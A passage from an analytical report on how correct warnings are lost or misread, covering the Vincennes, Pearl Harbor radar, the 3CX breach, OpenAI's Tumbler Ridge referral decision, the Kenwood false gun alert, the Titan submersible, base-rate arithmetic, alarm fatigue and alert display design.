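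3CX did investigate, but with a weak test. Both the customer and the company checked whether other security products also flagged the application, but new malware often doesn't trigger several products. Those that look for known malicious files have nothing to match it against, so the first product to detect it may be the only one for days. Repeating the scan added little because it relied on the same limited information. It would have been more useful to ask SentinelOne what the application had done to trigger the alert.

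Meanwhile, customers were running a program that could contact the attackers' servers and download more malware. Elastic, another security software maker, found that the downloaded malware appeared designed to steal information. Galea eventually advised customers to uninstall the application.

3CX now has a forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where staff promise to take reports to the company whose product raised the alert. This is a better procedure, but staff do not always wait for an answer. In the undated thread *False positive EDR System Alert*, an employee marked a different alert as a false positive because no further information had arrived and nobody had reported anything similar, but also encouraged the customer to keep asking the antivirus company why its software had raised the alert. The alert may well have been false, but nobody in the thread had yet confirmed that.

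### How much of this is hindsight?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. The operators in these cases had other things to attend to and did not know, as readers now do, which alert mattered. Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, made this point to the Senate, and it was true even though it was convenient for the company. Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014) reports him saying that Target was asking hard questions about its earlier judgements "with the benefit of hindsight and new information".

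Knowing the outcome can affect witnesses' memories too. The Army board asked Lockard for what he actually remembered, "not colored by what has happened since". Tyler's own account seems to have become firmer over time. A few weeks after the attack he said that the planes "probably might be friendly", but the summary of his later oral history says he had been certain that they were B-17s. After the Vincennes fired, one of the ship's supervisors remembered seeing the airliner at 7,800 feet and six miles away. The tapes show that it was falling through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit. The error also got into the first official account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* records that Crowe initially announced that the plane had been diving.

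It is fairer to judge operators by whether the information that would have corrected their mistake was available at the time, and how long they had to find it. Tyler had at least half an hour, but the radar could not show whose planes they were. To find out, he would have had to telephone someone who knew when the B-17s were due and how many were coming. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was on the adviser's console, where he could have read it at a glance, but he had less than a minute to think of looking. Target and 3CX had days, and could have looked up the suspicious server addresses or asked SentinelOne for its evidence. It is therefore harder to excuse them on the grounds that their mistakes are obvious only in hindsight.

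Hindsight also affects which cases become known. Investigators studied these four because each ended badly. Nobody held an inquiry into the other alerts that Target's analysts dismissed, most of which may have been harmless. Dismissing an alert can be reasonable where false alarms are common. The four cases therefore show how people can misread correct information, but not how often they do.

Databases of AI incidents may make this gap worse. If a database accepts a case only when an AI system has made an error, its editors will leave out the 3CX alert, because SentinelOne's software was right. Kahn and colleagues introduce AI incidents as cases in which systems "failed or erred" and users did not correct them, although in their own Aegis example the system was right and its users were wrong. A correct alert that somebody dismisses without harm is even less likely to reach a database. This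 is a reason to suspect under-recording, but to measure it, researchers would need organisations to keep the alerts that their staff dismiss and check later which ones were right.

### Four ways to lose a correct warning

The cases support a rough sorting by the point at which the correct information was lost.

| Misreading | Example | What it would look like at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen | The air warfare adviser on the Vincennes did not look at the altitude on his console | The guard is away from the screen |
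| Misperceived | The coordinator apparently read a climbing plane as a descending one | The guard looks at a picture of a rifle and sees an umbrella |
| Explained away | Tyler took the echo for B-17s, and 3CX took the alert for a false positive | The guard sees a pistol and assumes that it belongs to a visiting police officer |
| Not passed on | Crew on the Sides recognised a civilian flight, but the tactical action officer did not recall hearing so | The guard believes the alert but the message never reaches the police |

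Each kind of mistake needs a different remedy. After the Vincennes disaster, Crowe recommended finding a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. That would help a captain who is not looking at the right console, but it would not have helped Tyler, who heard Lockard's report correctly and had an innocent explanation for it. He needed a way to test that explanation, such as a telephone number for someone who was expecting the bombers.

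Misreading a warning can also keep an operator from passing it on. Tyler did not pass the report on, but he told the Roberts Commission that he would have if he had thought the planes were hostile. A rule about whom to call would have helped only if it had applied to planes he believed were friendly.

Some cases are hard to classify. Target's team probably explained the alerts away, but nobody outside the company can be sure without knowing what its analysts thought. If the coordinator on the Vincennes called out the correct range and his listeners took it for an altitude, the error arose in the conversation, not in his perception. The tapes recorded the data in the ship's computers and which buttons many of the operators pressed, but they could not record what the coordinator believed he was reading.

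## How do organisations turn a sound judgement into a bad outcome?

Lieutenant Tyler drew the wrong conclusion from a correct radar report, but harm can also follow when people draw the right conclusion, because of what their organisation does next. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over violent posts in June 2025 but did not tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people. At a Maryland high school, staff cancelled a false gun alert within two minutes, but armed police still came and handcuffed students. The company that ran the Titan submersible kept diving after its monitoring system, which did not use AI, recorded signs of hull damage in 2022.

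### Tumbler Ridge, 2025–2026

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for what the company calls "furtherance of violent activities". The user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Van Dort (2026) writes in the law journal article *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian police, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police.

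On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then killed a teaching assistant and five pupils at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI's referral threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, instead quotes the company as requiring a "credible or imminent plan", which would cover a credible plan for next year. But OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026), which implies that a case had to meet both conditions.

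The attack came eight months after the ban, so even in hindsight the danger in June 2025 was probably not imminent. The managers who declined to refer the account may therefore have applied their rule correctly. If so, the fault lay in the rule, which excluded dangerous people who were not yet ready to act.

Hindsight can distort how we judge the decision. In June 2025 OpenAI had the user's posts and knew that its employees disagreed about them, but it did not know that she would attack a school. She also had a history of mental health contacts with the police, though nothing published suggests that OpenAI knew of it. If some of those contacts came before June 2025, a referral would have combined the police's information with OpenAI's, but nobody knows what the police would have done next.

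Outsiders cannot judge how alarming the posts were, because OpenAI has not released them. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's government asked for the chats and OpenAI refused. The province sued the company in San Francisco in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI's leaders overruled the review team's recommendation to make a referral and that a single call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and their families, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

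The ban did little to reduce the danger. It enforced OpenAI's terms of use, and the user opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

In a letter written sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary explained how OpenAI had changed its referral rule. "Several months ago", the company had brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. It had also relaxed its criteria, because a user may be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new criteria if it discovered it today. That admission deserves some caution, since any other answer would have been very hard to give so soon after the deaths. If OpenAI relaxed the rule before the attack, as the letter implies,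 it could have reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old one, but O'Leary does not mention any such review.

She also promised a direct contact point for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the automated system's thresholds. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, replied that the apology was "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

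### Why have a high referral threshold at all?

Even after a massacre, there are good reasons for a company not to report every violent conversation. People write about violence when they are drafting thrillers, playing games, describing intrusive thoughts or venting about an employer. In a letter, O'Leary defends the old caution on privacy grounds, pointing out that the vast majority of OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users behave responsibly. Some people in distress might also stop confiding in a chatbot, or in anyone, if they expected a visit from the police.

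Weak reports also compete for attention with strong ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that reviewers examine 10,000 accounts in a year and that ten of the users will go on to attack somebody. Under a strict rule, the reviewers report 100 accounts to the police, including three of the ten. Under a loose rule, they report 5,000, including nine. The loose rule finds six more attackers but also produces 4,894 more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone. Many people would accept those extra reports if each led only to a quick check of police files. They are much harder to accept if armed officers visit every address, or if the police receive so many reports that they skim them all and miss the nine.

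The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after a referral. A company that can refer cases only to the police has reason to keep the threshold high. It could set a lower one if a gentler intermediate step were available. Giansante reports that Canada's AI minister and Altman discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decides whether to notify the police.

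Giansante mainly objects that the company sets its own threshold and faces no penalty for getting it wrong, so its incentives favour doing nothing. Banks, by contrast, have a legal duty to report transactions linked to money laundering. This is a fair criticism of who makes the rule, but it does not settle where the threshold should be. If the law punished only failures to report, the company would protect itself by reporting nearly everything, and the police would have to find the nine among the 5,000.

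### Kenwood High School, 2025

On the evening of 20 October 2025, students at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County were waiting outside for a ride home after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of crisps. The county's schools use Omnilert, an AI system that searches camera images for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

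| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

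Allen recalled about eight police cars, with officers pointing guns at him. They ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him. A later lawsuit alleges that officers handcuffed and searched four teenagers.

The AI raised a false alert and the reviewers correctly cancelled it, so the safeguard had nominally worked. Under the district's procedure, safety staff either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it and take no further action. Principals receive the same notifications only "for awareness purposes". The Kenwood principal did not know that the safety office had cancelled the alert, and reported it eleven minutes after the cancellation.

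Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated how that happened, and The Baltimore Banner reported its findings. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. A careful person would zoom in on a blurred picture of a possible gun, but investigators found that doing so on a phone could cause the user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the grounds.

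Fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The inspector general recommended reviewing that number. Each extra person who is notified only for awareness can still act on the alert. Investigators heard that administrators and principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify it because nobody produced attendance records. They found only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. They recommended training twice a year, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone would see alerts in the same format.

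People still disagree about what set off the alert. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. The inspector general's office found no evidence of racial bias. Allen's grandfather disputes that finding and has also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students.

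Four current and former students filed *Allen v. Omnilert* in the county's circuit court on 17 November 2026, suing the company, the county, the school board and individual officials. *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) gives the students' side. It says the system reported a 90 per cent probability of a gun, and that school officials already knew it regularly produced false alerts. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) presents the case as a test of whether vendors can be held responsible for their systems' mistakes. The court has not yet ruled.

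### The Titan, 2022–2023

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded while descending to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. Its operator, OceanGate, had built the passenger compartment around a carbon-fibre cylinder, an unusual choice for a deep-sea vessel, and relied on sensors to warn it when the cylinder was wearing out. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) explains how the warning system worked and what its data showed.

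Eight acoustic sensors monitored the hull for small cracks. During a dive, 30 "hits" triggered a yellow warning and 50 triggered a red one, at which the pilot was supposed to abort. The count reset to zero for each dive and excluded hits at the surface. Sixteen strain gauges measured how much the hull deformed under pressure, and OceanGate's staff studied those readings after the dive.

On 15 July 2022, as the Titan came up from its eightieth dive, people inside it and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of acoustic activity, and some strain readings jumped. Staff and passengers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. The chief executive, Stockton Rush, looked at the data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens". OceanGate did not thoroughly inspect the hull, according to The Safety Mag's *Titan submersible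 hull strength never validated, TSB finds*. The Titan dived again four days later and made three more dives that month.

The readings from those dives contained a clearer warning, but OceanGate's graphs made it hard to see. OceanGate plotted strain and depth side by side, each against time. The NTSB plotted strain directly against depth, a standard way to examine how a material responds to load. Up to dive 80, strain rose in a straight line with depth. From dive 81, some gauges showed a curve near the surface and a straight line only further down, which suggested that layers of the carbon fibre had separated. The NTSB concluded that OceanGate should have taken the Titan out of service immediately after dive 80.

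According to Professional Mariner's *Titan report calls for stronger oversight of submersibles*, a US Coast Guard inquiry also found that OceanGate should have analysed the 2022 data and acted on it. The Titan still reached the Titanic twice more after the bang, and the NTSB thinks the hull suffered further damage of unknown origin after those dives. OceanGate had left the submersible uncovered in a car park in freezing weather and then towed it about 2,900 nautical miles over open sea. The NTSB named inadequate engineering as the probable cause of the disaster and the flawed analysis of the sensor data as a contributing cause.

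The sensor data was correct in 2022, but there is no sign that anyone at OceanGate interpreted it correctly. Two directors had earlier made sound judgements about the company's first carbon-fibre hull, and both lost their jobs as a result. In January 2018 the director of marine operations reported visible flaws in the hull's cylinder. Rush recorded a conversation with him about it, and the company dismissed him four days later. In 2019, after an employee found a crack in the same hull, the director of engineering told Rush that it was "done" and refused to approve that summer's expedition, for which OceanGate had already booked clients. The company dismissed him too, although it cancelled the expedition and later scrapped the hull. Anyone reading the data in 2022 would have had reason to hesitate before objecting.

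Other employees told investigators that OceanGate held frequent safety meetings and encouraged people to speak up. Both accounts can be true, since several of the favourable ones concerned everyday injuries and small boats, while the critics were mainly discussing the submersible's design. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded in *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* that power dynamics and "social and psychological factors" had hindered the company's management of risk.

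### How the right answer lost its effect

At Kenwood, three officials had the authority to cancel the alert, but their decision did not bind anyone else. The principal could still contact the school resource officer, who could call the precinct. One of the three officials worked with the county police and had rejected the alert eleven minutes before the school's own officer passed it on as genuine. At OpenAI, the employees who read the posts could only make recommendations. Managers made the decision, and the police would have decided whether to visit the user.

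One person should not decide everything. Rush ran OceanGate, reviewed the sensor data, decided whether to dive and was one of its two trained pilots. Dividing authority protects people when it gives somebody the power to stop a dangerous action. OceanGate's director of engineering had briefly used such a power in 2019, and then lost his job. At Kenwood, the safety officials could not stop the call because they did not know about it.

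The Kenwood alert also spread more easily than its cancellation. The alert came with a video that people were likely to look at closely, while the cancellation was a line of text. Once the principal had spoken to the resource officer, people passed the alert on by word of mouth, but the cancellation remained only on the phones. Its content changed along the way: Omnilert had flagged an object that might be a gun, but the officers who drove to the school were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. This can happen without anyone lying, because people who relay an alarm tend to mention the danger and leave out the uncertainty, particularly when they are in a hurry.

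*Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) draws on two older ideas that help explain the sequence. The sociologist Charles Perrow called a system "tightly coupled" if one event follows another so fast that people have little chance to intervene. At Kenwood, people had plenty of time to intervene for eleven minutes and very little afterwards. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. The other idea, from Leveson's work, is that anyone who controls a process needs an up-to-date picture of its state. At 7:17, the principal acted on a picture that had been accurate at 7:04. A rule requiring people to check an alert's current status before passing it on would have dealt with this directly, and so would a cancellation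 that replaced the image on the screen.

OpenAI did not pass the alarm on to anyone outside the company. Advice to "escalate more" might have helped in Tumbler Ridge, but it would have been wrong at Kenwood, where the principal escalated an alert that others had already dealt with. An organisation has to decide whether its channels should mainly guard against failing to escalate or escalating needlessly, and it will usually need some protection against both.

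The evidence of commercial pressure is strongest for the Titan. OceanGate took paying clients on every expedition to the Titanic, and Rush had rejected independent certification as "too expensive", according to an industry representative who spoke to him. This does not prove that he was thinking about money when he read the data from dive 80. The claim that OpenAI's incentives favoured silence is based on how companies in its position tend to behave, and no published document shows a commercial motive for this decision. The Baltimore County schools had a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert, but nothing indicates that the contract influenced the principal, whose strongest incentive was probably to avoid ignoring a real gun.

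Organisations can also get used to danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but the shuttle came back safely each time. Engineers and managers gradually came to treat this damage as an acceptable risk, even though the design did not allow for it. Nobody had to knowingly break a rule, because the group's idea of what was normal had changed.

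OceanGate's behaviour after dive 80 fits this description fairly well. Rush had heard a sharp noise on a dive in 2021, like "a slap of the ruler on the table", and the submersible had survived. By the time of the bang, it had reached the Titanic about ten times. "Let's dive again" treats survival as a test of safety, but a gradually weakening hull survives every dive until it fails. However, the company had scrapped its first hull over a crack, so it could still recognise some warnings. Rush's habit of dismissing critics may explain as much as any gradual drift.

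Something milder may have happened in Baltimore County. Omnilert had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. As long as reviewers cancelled the rest, false alerts would have seemed a harmless nuisance, and nobody had much reason to ask what would happen if a principal missed a cancellation. The principal, however, had clearly not grown used to the alerts. No public evidence suggests normalisation at OpenAI, where employees argued about the account instead of letting it pass without question.

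### Does this way of looking at accidents blame the user?

Emphasising human interpretation could suit the companies that sell AI systems. If the outcome depends on what people do with an alert, a vendor can say that its product worked and the customer misused it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, Elish argues, the person nearest to a complex automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

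Kenwood came close to this. School officials said that Omnilert had worked as intended. The district and the police promised to ensure that staff "fully understand and follow established protocols", which implies that the protocols were sound and someone had failed to follow them. The most obvious person to blame was the principal, who had not designed the text message, chosen the recipients or raised the false alert. A new principal with the same phone and instructions could easily make the same mistake.

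A socio-technical analysis should make that kind of blame harder to justify. The inspector general's findings on the phone display and the list of recipients help explain the mistake without assuming that the principal was careless. The vendor also bears some responsibility, because if its system had raised fewer false alerts, the principal might never have had to look for a cancellation.

Elish's idea does not fit every case in which a person takes the blame. Rush had more control over the Titan than anyone else, so criticising him does not deflect blame from the machine. In British Columbia, the blame has moved from the people nearest the alert to OpenAI's leaders. The province accuses them of overruling their reviewers, and the chief executive apologised.

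But an analysis that finds causes everywhere can leave nobody responsible, which a large organisation may welcome. Accident investigators partly avoid this problem by separating the question of what caused an accident from the question of who is to blame. The Canadian board states that it is not its function to assign fault or determine liability. Because the courts decide who must pay, the board is free to examine everything that contributed to a loss.

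The Kenwood students are seeking damages from those they hold responsible, according to *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's campaign page for the case. They also want a court order stopping the county and its schools from using Omnilert or anything comparable until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

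## Why do trained people misread a correct alert?

The Kenwood students want schools to verify alerts properly, but reviewers will still mostly see false alarms. When guns are rare, even a very accurate camera flags far more harmless objects than guns. Reviewers therefore have good reason to doubt any single alert, and they will occasionally dismiss a real one. Their expectations, the layout of the screen and the way it presents probabilities can make that mistake more likely.

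### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose a camera system has a *sensitivity* of 99 per cent, meaning that it flags 99 of every 100 guns, and a *false-alarm rate* of 1 per cent, meaning that it flags one in every 100 harmless objects. Suppose too that only one object in 10,000 is a gun, a figure known as the *base rate*. Among a million objects:

1. There are 100 guns, and the system flags 99 of them.
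2. There are 999,900 harmless objects, and the system flags 1 per cent of them, or 9,999.
3. The guard therefore receives 99 + 9,999 = 10,098 alerts.
4. The positive predictive value (PPV) is 99 ÷ 10,098, or about 0.98 per cent.

About one alert in 100 is a true positive. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and p the base rate, the general formula is:

PPV = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

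Perfect sensitivity would barely help, because almost all the alerts come from harmless objects. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, the same as the base rate.

In this example, 99 per cent of alerts are false, but people can easily take "a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent" to mean that only 1 per cent are. Doctors make a similar mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a breast-cancer test that detects 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive actually have it, but doctors asked for this figure often give the test's sensitivity, 80 per cent, instead.

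The worked example resembles what happened in Baltimore County, where fewer than 1 per cent of Omnilert's alerts required a call to the police. That figure only approximates the positive predictive value, because some real guns, such as a police officer's, need no call. It also does not measure sensitivity, because nobody has counted the guns the cameras missed. According to The Baltimore Banner, the system searches images from 9,500 cameras, so its thousands of alerts could amount to no more than one per camera in two years. The system may have made very few mistakes for the number of images it examined and still have produced almost nothing but false alarms.

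The same arithmetic applies to AI that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems that used a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital software. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. But the model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and only 2 to 4 per cent of its individual high scores came within the four hours before sepsis began. A separate validation of the same model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap. It counted 14.5 per cent of alerts as correct by hospital stay but about 4 per cent by prediction,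 or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A vendor could truthfully quote the per-stay figure to a hospital whose nurses experience something closer to the per-prediction figure.

A guard who dismissed every alert in the worked example would be right 99 times in 100 but miss every gun. When one alert in 100 is real, a check is worth making if missing a gun would be more than 100 times as bad as making the check. A ten-second look at the picture easily meets that standard, but sending armed police to every alert may not.

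Unfortunately, a guard can come to believe from experience that even the ten seconds are wasted. After 50 alerts, a guard still has about a 60 per cent chance of never having seen a real one (0.99 to the power of 50). In that case, every careless dismissal will have been correct, and the guard will have had no sign that the habit is dangerous.

### What do people do after many false alarms?

Designers often set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible, and they accept the false alarms that result. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. Operators then lose trust in the alarms and respond to fewer of them, and more slowly, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

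Much of the evidence comes from intensive care, where most alarms come from conventional monitors and pumps, not AI. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 alarms per patient per day there, more than 80 per cent of which require no clinical action. It uses the term *alarm fatigue* for staff becoming desensitised by these alarms and responding late or not at all. Estimates vary widely. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day and that 86 to 99.5 per cent of alarms are false. A study cited by *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* found 45.5 alarms per patient per hour, with a positive predictive value of 36.2 per cent for all devices and 7.6 per cent for infusion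 pumps. Some of this disagreement may be about what to count, since an alarm about a real but harmless dip in a patient's pulse needs no action but is not false.

More than half of nurses disable or silence alarms, according to the review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, and the US Food and Drug Administration has attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. Staff worry that AI will add more alarms. All 14 people interviewed at a heart and chest intensive-care unit for *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* brought up alarm fatigue. One estimated that 85 per cent of the alarms were false but added, "You are obligated by ethics to check every one of them."

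Drivers do not always behave this way. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored hazard warnings whether or not they were reliable. Some earlier simulator studies had also found that drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In one, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a hazard. The warnings may have mattered so little because drivers were already watching the road, whereas a nurse at the other end of the ward has less information about the patient.

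The obvious remedy is fewer alarms, which hospitals can often achieve without new equipment. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* notes that nurses often leave monitors on their default settings, and cites a study in which training them to set limits for each patient reduced false alarms and alarm fatigue. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses who received a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits more often than a control group. They also had fewer repeated alarms and responded faster than before. But the gains can be modest. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 38.9 per cent of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9 per cent afterwards.

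Another option is to silence repeat alerts. Wong's team calculated that doing this for eight hours after the first sepsis alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts. A high share would still be false, so nurses would have fewer alerts to handle but not much more reason to believe the next one.

### Expecting to find nothing

People also miss rare things because they are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this on breast-screening specialists in a busy hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, so slowly that only about 1 per cent of the images they read showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in their normal work and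 12 per cent of the same cancers in the session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal work.

The two settings also differed in that no patient's treatment depended on the later session, but that should have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic. Laboratory experiments also show that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In one described by *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7 per cent of targets when one in two images contained a target, 16 per cent when one in ten did and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there, and need more convincing before they report a target.

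Evans and colleagues think this caution is usually sensible, as when someone doubts that they just saw a flying saucer. It becomes a problem when a miss could lead to someone's death. The guard in the worked example would see a real gun in about one in 100 alerts, roughly the rate at which the radiologists saw cancer in the clinic. But the effect on the guard might be weaker because the camera has already marked where to look.

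People can be misled by a specific explanation they already have in mind, as well as by a general expectation that nothing is wrong. Lieutenant Tyler took a radar echo for the bombers he was expecting, and the crew of the Vincennes may have interpreted an airliner's movements as the attack they feared. In both cases, information that should have counted against the explanation was interpreted to fit it.

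People also have expectations about what an AI system is meant to do. In Müller (2025), *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, 33 participants watched a video explaining that a simulated AI's only job was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. They then viewed 48 image sequences of people standing or moving near railway tracks, with red highlights on those the AI had detected, and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

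When the AI missed people who were hard to see, its average rating was 82 if they were far away and outside the train's path, but 36 if they were close and in its path. Differences in visibility may explain some of this gap. But when the missed people were in plain sight, the ratings were still about 65 for those outside the path and 45 for those in it. Participants were judging the AI on a task they knew it did not have. A guard could make the same mistake with a gun alert by treating it as a judgement that somebody is dangerous, when the system has only found an object shaped like a gun.

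### Do drills help?

If people miss guns because they rarely see them, a school could show them more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2 per cent of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten "bursts" of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and told participants after each burst image whether they had been right. Participants no longer missed more targets when targets were rare, but they raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to say yes without getting better at telling targets from harmless objects. Two later studies, of working baggage screeners and of specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer, found that this ability also improved.

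The benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen images. Chen and Howe tried to make it last by adding extra targets throughout, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. They compared this with having two people check every image, in two experiments with 34 participants each. The extra targets raised both hits and false alarms, with no convincing evidence that people got better at telling images with a target from those without, and they advised against a clinical trial.

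People checking an AI agent's work also seem to lose their vigilance quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants who had just seen the agent make a visible mistake resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that an annual drill would do little to keep a guard attentive the following week.

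*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a research team that tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher, and found that only the bursts increased detection of rare targets. Rewards may also help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets improved people's detection of rare ones, although rarity still had a stronger influence than reward.

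The content of a drill matters too. Chen and Howe report that seeing tools often in luggage helped people find a rarer tool, but seeing water bottles often did not help them find a gun. A school would therefore do best to test its guards with pictures of guns from its own cameras, and to tell them each time whether they were right. It would also need a reliable way to stop the test alerts from reaching the police.

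### What should the screen show?

A false alarm takes more attention when it looks like everything else on the screen. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared four levels of support for operators of a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students, with some staff who knew the process, so the results may not carry over to experienced operators. The first group had a basic alarm display, and the second had one that filtered and ranked alarms by priority. The third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had all this plus an AI system that detected faults early and recommended what to do.

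Ranking the alarms made little difference in the two simpler emergencies. In the hardest one, a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms, the group with ranked alarms made fewer serious errors. The evidence for this is modest because the researchers made dozens of comparisons. The same group also adjusted the equipment less accurately and had longer response times. The paper treats the longer times as a drawback. But it defines response time in this emergency as the time of the last action before the temperature spiked, so a longer time may partly mean that operators kept control for longer.

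The AI system helped operators most in the simpler emergencies, where they needed it least. In those, the group that had it reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the group with the AI system acknowledged more alarms.

Kenwood suggests making everyone who received an alert acknowledge its cancellation. That might have alerted the principal in time, but there seems to be no published test of the idea. Acknowledging an alarm usually means pressing a button, and Amazu and colleagues regard many acknowledgements as a possible sign that the operator has not recognised which alarm is critical. If fewer than one alert in 100 needs the police, staff would have to acknowledge nearly 100 cancellations for every real emergency, and they might soon do so without reading them. Removing the original picture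 when somebody cancels the alert would not depend on staff reading the cancellation.

### What does "87 per cent confidence" mean?

Many AI systems display a confidence score with each alert. According to *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a neural network usually calculates this score in its last layer, using a function that converts its raw outputs into numbers that add up to one. In a model made of many decision trees, the score can be the share of trees that voted for the answer. Both scores are calculated without anyone checking whether that particular answer is correct.

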